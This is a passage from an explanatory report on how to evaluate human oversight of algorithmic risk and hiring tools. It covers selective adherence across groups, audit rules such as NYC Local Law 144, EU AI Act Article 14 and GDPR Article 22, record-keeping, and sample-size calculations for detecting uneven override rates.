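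Forcing adherence changes only the decisions that people now override, so those are the ones to evaluate. Suppose judges override 100 recommendations in each of two groups, and the algorithm was right in 70 of those cases in group A and 40 in group B. Enforcing the advice would produce 40 more correct decisions for group A and 20 fewer for group B, so overall accuracy would rise even though group B would be worse off.

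A rule can also help some members of a group and harm others. In Virginia, for example, enforcing the sentencing tool's advice might have helped an older Black defendant and harmed a younger one. An evaluator should therefore examine combinations of traits, such as race and age.

Staff may also change how they answer the questions behind a score when they lose the power to override recommendations. An officer could, for example, decide that 25 hours of work a week does not count as employment. A court considering mandatory adherence should test the rule on scores that staff produce under it, since they had less reason to adjust the answers behind older scores.

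### Testing final decisions, not stated trust

Surveys are a cheap but unreliable way to evaluate a remedy, because what people say about a tool is a poor guide to how they use it. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 79 percent of judges said their decisions always or often agreed with pretrial recommendations. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation 70 percent of the time even when the judge had not seen it. Many of the surveyed judges might therefore have made the same decisions without advice.

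In most of the hearings that Esthappan observed, judges began by announcing that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions, then departed from it when they saw fit. In Pennsylvania, even judges who called themselves "cheerleaders" for risk assessment dismissed the state's sentencing tool. Training that raised trust in the tool might not change either group's decisions.

A trial of a remedy should therefore randomly assign decision-makers to the new arrangement or the existing one and compare final decisions by group. It should also track outcomes, and estimate or bound those that nobody can observe. When the remedy is a set of common definitions or a new display, it makes sense to assign whole offices, because colleagues in different arms of the trial would otherwise share what they had learned. A trial of a remedy meant to protect decision-makers from blame needs to be long enough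 to include an election or a widely reported crime, because the remedy might work under pressure but show no effect in a few quiet months.

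## Audit rules and monitoring in use

A trial of a remedy ends after a few months or years, but staff may go on using the tool for much longer. Legal requirements largely determine whether anyone keeps checking how they use it. Current rules mostly cover the algorithm's output or the powers of the person who oversees it. Evaluating the combined system also requires comparing how people responded to the same advice for different groups.

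| Rule | What it covers | What an evaluator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Override rates by group for the same advice |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Whether a person can understand and override the system | Whether people use that power evenly |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether a person has a real part in the decision | Whether that part is the same for every group |

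### New York's impact ratio

Local Law 144 bars employers in New York City from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation:

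impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor then reports ratios of these shares by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. The rule sets no pass mark and attaches no consequence to a low ratio, such as the 0.33 for Asian women in the department's example of a "culture fit" score. Readers can, however, compare the ratios with the 80% rule of thumb.

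A tool can have a good ratio even if its users hire unequally. For example, recruiters might interview 80% of the men and 50% of the women whom a tool recommends, and nobody else.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | |
| Recommended by the tool | 200 (40%) | 190 (38%) | 0.95 |
| Interviewed | 160 (32%) | 95 (19%) | 0.59 |

If the employer then hires the same share of the men and women it interviews, the gap carries through to the jobs.

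Whether the audit finds this gap depends on what the auditor counts as selection. The rule allows either the tool's classification or progress to the next stage of hiring, and one of its examples counts applicants chosen for interview after the employer used a tool. An auditor would report 0.59 by counting interviews and 0.95 by counting recommendations. For a tool that gives scores, the required ratio doesn't reflect recruiters' decisions or the employer's cutoff score. Women could be as likely as men to score above the median but much less likely to reach the top 5 percent, who get the interviews.

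An audit that counts interviews can still miss selective adherence at a single firm, because the rule lets employers share an audit based on pooled data. Suppose ten firms of equal size use the same tool. Nine interview 40% of both men and women, while the tenth interviews 40% of men and 20% of women. The pooled ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.95, although the tenth firm's ratio is 0.50. That firm can rely on the shared audit as long as it contributed its data.

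The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If recruiters give a score the same weight as work experience, the tool falls outside the law, even though they could easily follow the score unevenly across groups.

Enforcement has been weak as well. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city found one problem in 32 published bias audits, but the New York State Comptroller reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls about these tools to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible.

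Illinois regulates the employer's conduct more directly. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The ban could in principle cover recruiters who follow a fair tool's advice more closely for some groups than for others. But someone would first have to notice the pattern, which requires records of what the recruiters did.

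### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and criminal proceedings, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse it (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for decisions made by people.

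Article 14 says that oversight should reduce risks to fundamental rights, which include the right not to suffer discrimination. A regulator could therefore argue that oversight is ineffective if officials correct the system's mistakes for one group and not another. But the article does not mention selective adherence or require anyone to compare overrides by group, so an organisation could give its staff all the powers listed there and never find out whether they correct mistakes evenly across groups.

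Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias named in the Act. They warn that developers may respond by encouraging overseers to reject too much advice. A general warning to overseers about automation bias could also affect groups differently. Suppose officials already doubt low-risk scores for minority families and accept high-risk ones. If the warning makes them more sceptical only of scores that surprise them, they will reject even more of the low-risk scores for those families.

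The Act also divides responsibility in a way that makes uneven overrides hard to spot. Developers must identify the oversight measures, but they may know little about how a particular employer or court uses the system. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) criticise the Act in *Better together?* for not requiring developers and the organisations using the system to cooperate on these measures before it goes into use. Article 12 requires the system to keep logs, and Article 72 requires developers to monitor it after sale. A log of outputs can reveal selective adherence only if someone links it to the final decisions and to the group each person belongs to.

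Proving bias after a decision has been made is difficult too. Laux and Ruschemeier note that one decision can rarely show that a person relied too much on a system. They suggest that experts examine the conditions of oversight, including time stamps that show how long each decision took. Selective adherence is even harder to prove from one case, because it is a difference in how often people follow advice across groups.

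The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed these obligations. Most would otherwise have applied from August 2026. Obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The earlier date generally applies to hiring tools.

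### When human involvement is only formal

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. European data protection authorities have advised that a decision still counts as solely automated if the human involvement is only a "token gesture", and that the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

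The SCHUFA ruling by the EU's Court of Justice concerned a German credit score. Laux and Ruschemeier read it to mean that a lender's decision can count as automated if the score was decisive, even when an employee could have decided otherwise. They conclude that an organisation could comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still make automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

This reasoning matters for selective adherence because a score may be decisive for only one group. Suppose loan officers refuse 98% of low-scoring applicants with a migrant background and 70% of other low-scoring applicants. The first group could argue more easily than the second that the score had in effect decided their cases. To settle this, a lender would need to know what its officers thought before they saw the score.

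In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR. The campaign group EDRi (2026) opposed them, and its *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped them. The GDPR proposals were still under negotiation in August 2026, when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* described the separate AI amendments, which were already in force.

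### Can people do what oversight rules ask?

Ben Green, who ran the Mechanical Turk bail experiments with Chen, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that such rules expect oversight that people generally cannot perform, and that they make faulty algorithms look acceptable by promising a safeguard that doesn't work. An agency can then blame the official who failed to correct the tool instead of answering for its decision to adopt it.

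Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review the agency's case and approve or reject it.

Good evidence supports Green's premise, including the Joint Research Centre experiment, in which overseers often rejected a biased model's advice without removing its bias. But the premise does not hold for all oversight. Allegheny's call screeners caught many wrong scores, and for some groups and outcomes the judge in Dane County made fewer mistakes than the algorithm would have. These exceptions do not undermine Green's proposal, because Green asks each agency to show that its own staff can oversee the algorithm effectively.

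Corrêa and colleagues give three reasons to keep human discretion that don't depend on people being more accurate on average: a person can correct some errors, answer for the decision and respond to circumstances that the system leaves out. In one of their examples, an employee misses deadlines after a bereavement. A system that measures only output would flag the employee, while a manager could allow more time. This is a strong argument for letting someone depart from the score, but not for leaving the departures unexamined. A manager may sympathise more easily with some employees than with others, and an employee who receives no allowance may never know that a colleague did.

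In *Algorithmic Realism* (2026), Green extends the argument from oversight to evaluation in general and proposes judging algorithms by their effects once people use them. In *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, an interview by Hendrix (2026), Green explains that an algorithm can meet targets for accuracy and fairness and still fail because its intended users misunderstand the information it provides or don't want it.

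Green traces this view partly to a project in Memphis, where a team built a model to predict which properties needed investment. The city lacked the money to act on the predictions, and the team's web platform stopped working soon after the handover. More accurate predictions would have solved neither problem. Nor would they help a bail tool that recommends supervised release in a county with no places in its supervision programme. Judges there may override the advice most often for the group that most needs supervision, and an evaluator who looked only at the scores would not see why.

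### What to record

An organisation can monitor selective adherence only if it records the advice and the decision together. This table shows a possible record for one bail case.

| Field | Example | Why the evaluator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown | Release; risk score 3 of 6; shown at 9:02 | Separates harsher from more lenient overrides |
| Provisional judgement | Detain; estimated risk 30% | Shows whether the advice may have changed the decision |
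| Final decision | Cash bail of $500; made at 9:06 | Shows what happened to the defendant |
| Reason | Threat to a witness in the police report | Suggests what the score may have missed |
| Decision-maker | Judge 14, Court 2 | Allows comparisons within a judge or court |
| Group | Race, sex and age | Allows comparisons between groups |
| Outcome | Returned to court; no new arrest | Helps to show whether the override was right |

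The first field should contain exactly what the judge saw, including the version of the tool. If the office stores only the latest score, a later correction could make a judge who followed the original advice appear to have overridden it. Staff can also change the answers behind a score, as one pretrial officer in Virginia did, so the log should keep those changes too.

A provisional judgement is useful only if the person records it before seeing the advice. The office can ask for provisional judgements in a random sample of cases. It can also ask people to give reasons for a sample of all decisions, including those that follow the advice.

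Group data can be stored in a separate file that decision-makers don't see. In the EU, information about ethnic origin has special legal protection, so an employer there needs a lawful basis for collecting it. The outcome field needs a code for "could not be observed" as well as "did not happen". Without that code, someone may later count every detained defendant as having committed no new crime.

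Time stamps can show whether a person had a realistic chance to consider the case. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green's comment to the *Financial Times* that overseers often have many cases and little time. If judges spend four minutes on one group's files and one minute on another's, their schedule may explain the gap in overrides.

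### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose judges override release advice for 10% of one group and 15% of another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, an evaluator needs this many cases in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two override rates. The number 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection, which statisticians call power. With rates of 0.10 and 0.15:

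n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680

The requirement changes quickly with the size of the difference, and it also rises as the rates approach 50%.

| Override rates | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,840 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |

Only cases with the same kind of advice count toward the required sample size. If a tool recommends release for 70% of each group, a court needs almost 1,000 cases per group to obtain 680 with release advice. Judges often override about half of detention advice, so detecting a 5-point difference in those overrides would take 1,560 cases with detention advice per group, or more than 5,000 cases per group in total. The formula assumes that cases are independent, so a court where each judge hears many of them will usually need more.

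### Small groups

Extra cases from a large group only partly make up for a shortage of cases from a small one. Suppose the group with the 15% override rate makes up a tenth of the cases. The evaluator then needs about 430 cases from that group and 3,900 from the other, or more than 4,300 in total instead of 1,360. Even with unlimited cases from the larger group, the evaluator would still need about 400 from the smaller one.

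A court with only 100 relevant cases a year from the smaller group would take four years to reach that number. After one year, with 900 cases from the larger group and an override rate of 10% there, the smaller group's rate would have to be about 22% for the court to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. A non-significant result would therefore be weak evidence against a 5-point gap.

Ratios are especially unstable in small groups. In one of the New York department's examples, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, giving an impact ratio of 0.79, just below the 80% mark. If one more advanced, the ratio would rise to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still publish its numbers and explain the exclusion. Leaving a small group out avoids a misleading ratio, but the smallest groups may then go untested.

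An evaluator can get more cases by combining several years or similar courts, but should compare groups within each court and year first and then average the differences. For very small groups, reading every override may be more informative than a significance test. The office should also read some cases where staff followed the advice, to see whether they missed similar warnings.

### Repeated looks at the data

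A court that repeatedly tests its records will eventually find a difference by chance. If override rates are truly equal, a single test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Testing all cases to date after each quarter raises the chance of at least one false alarm during the year to about 13 percent, and testing monthly raises it to about 20 percent.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the planned tests. With four tests a year, each would use a threshold of 1.25%, and detecting a difference between override rates of 10% and 15% in any one test would take about 970 cases per group instead of 680. A sequential plan needs fewer extra cases. It sets a very strict threshold for the early tests and one close to 5% for the last, so the early tests can detect very large gaps, but detecting modest ones usually takes more data.

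Testing many groups causes the same problem. Three group comparisons, each done separately for release and detention advice, make six tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a single review would be 26 percent. The court should choose its main comparison in advance and treat unexpected results in the other tests as leads to check with new cases.

### When to review and when to investigate

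How often to test depends on how quickly cases arrive. A busy court might check every month that the log is complete, run a planned statistical test each quarter and publish a full review each year. A small employer may need two or three years to collect enough cases for a useful test, but it can read a sample of files in the meantime. Reviews should continue as long as the tool is in use, because effects can fade, as they did in Kentucky.

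Some problems need attention before the next planned test. An office could open an inquiry when:

- the difference in override rates passes the planned statistical threshold and is large enough to matter, for example 5 points
- overrides for one group jump in the days after a widely reported crime
- scores, reasons or outcomes are missing more often for one group
- a sample of files shows staff accepting a reason for an override in one group and ignoring it in another
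- a new version of the tool or a new cut-off is followed by a sudden change in decisions

The second trigger requires checking individual days, not quarterly averages. After the tool changes, the evaluator should start a new comparison instead of adding later cases to the old one.

An inquiry should start with a check for errors in the log, followed by the tests of cause described earlier. The office should not order staff to equalise their override rates until it knows the cause.
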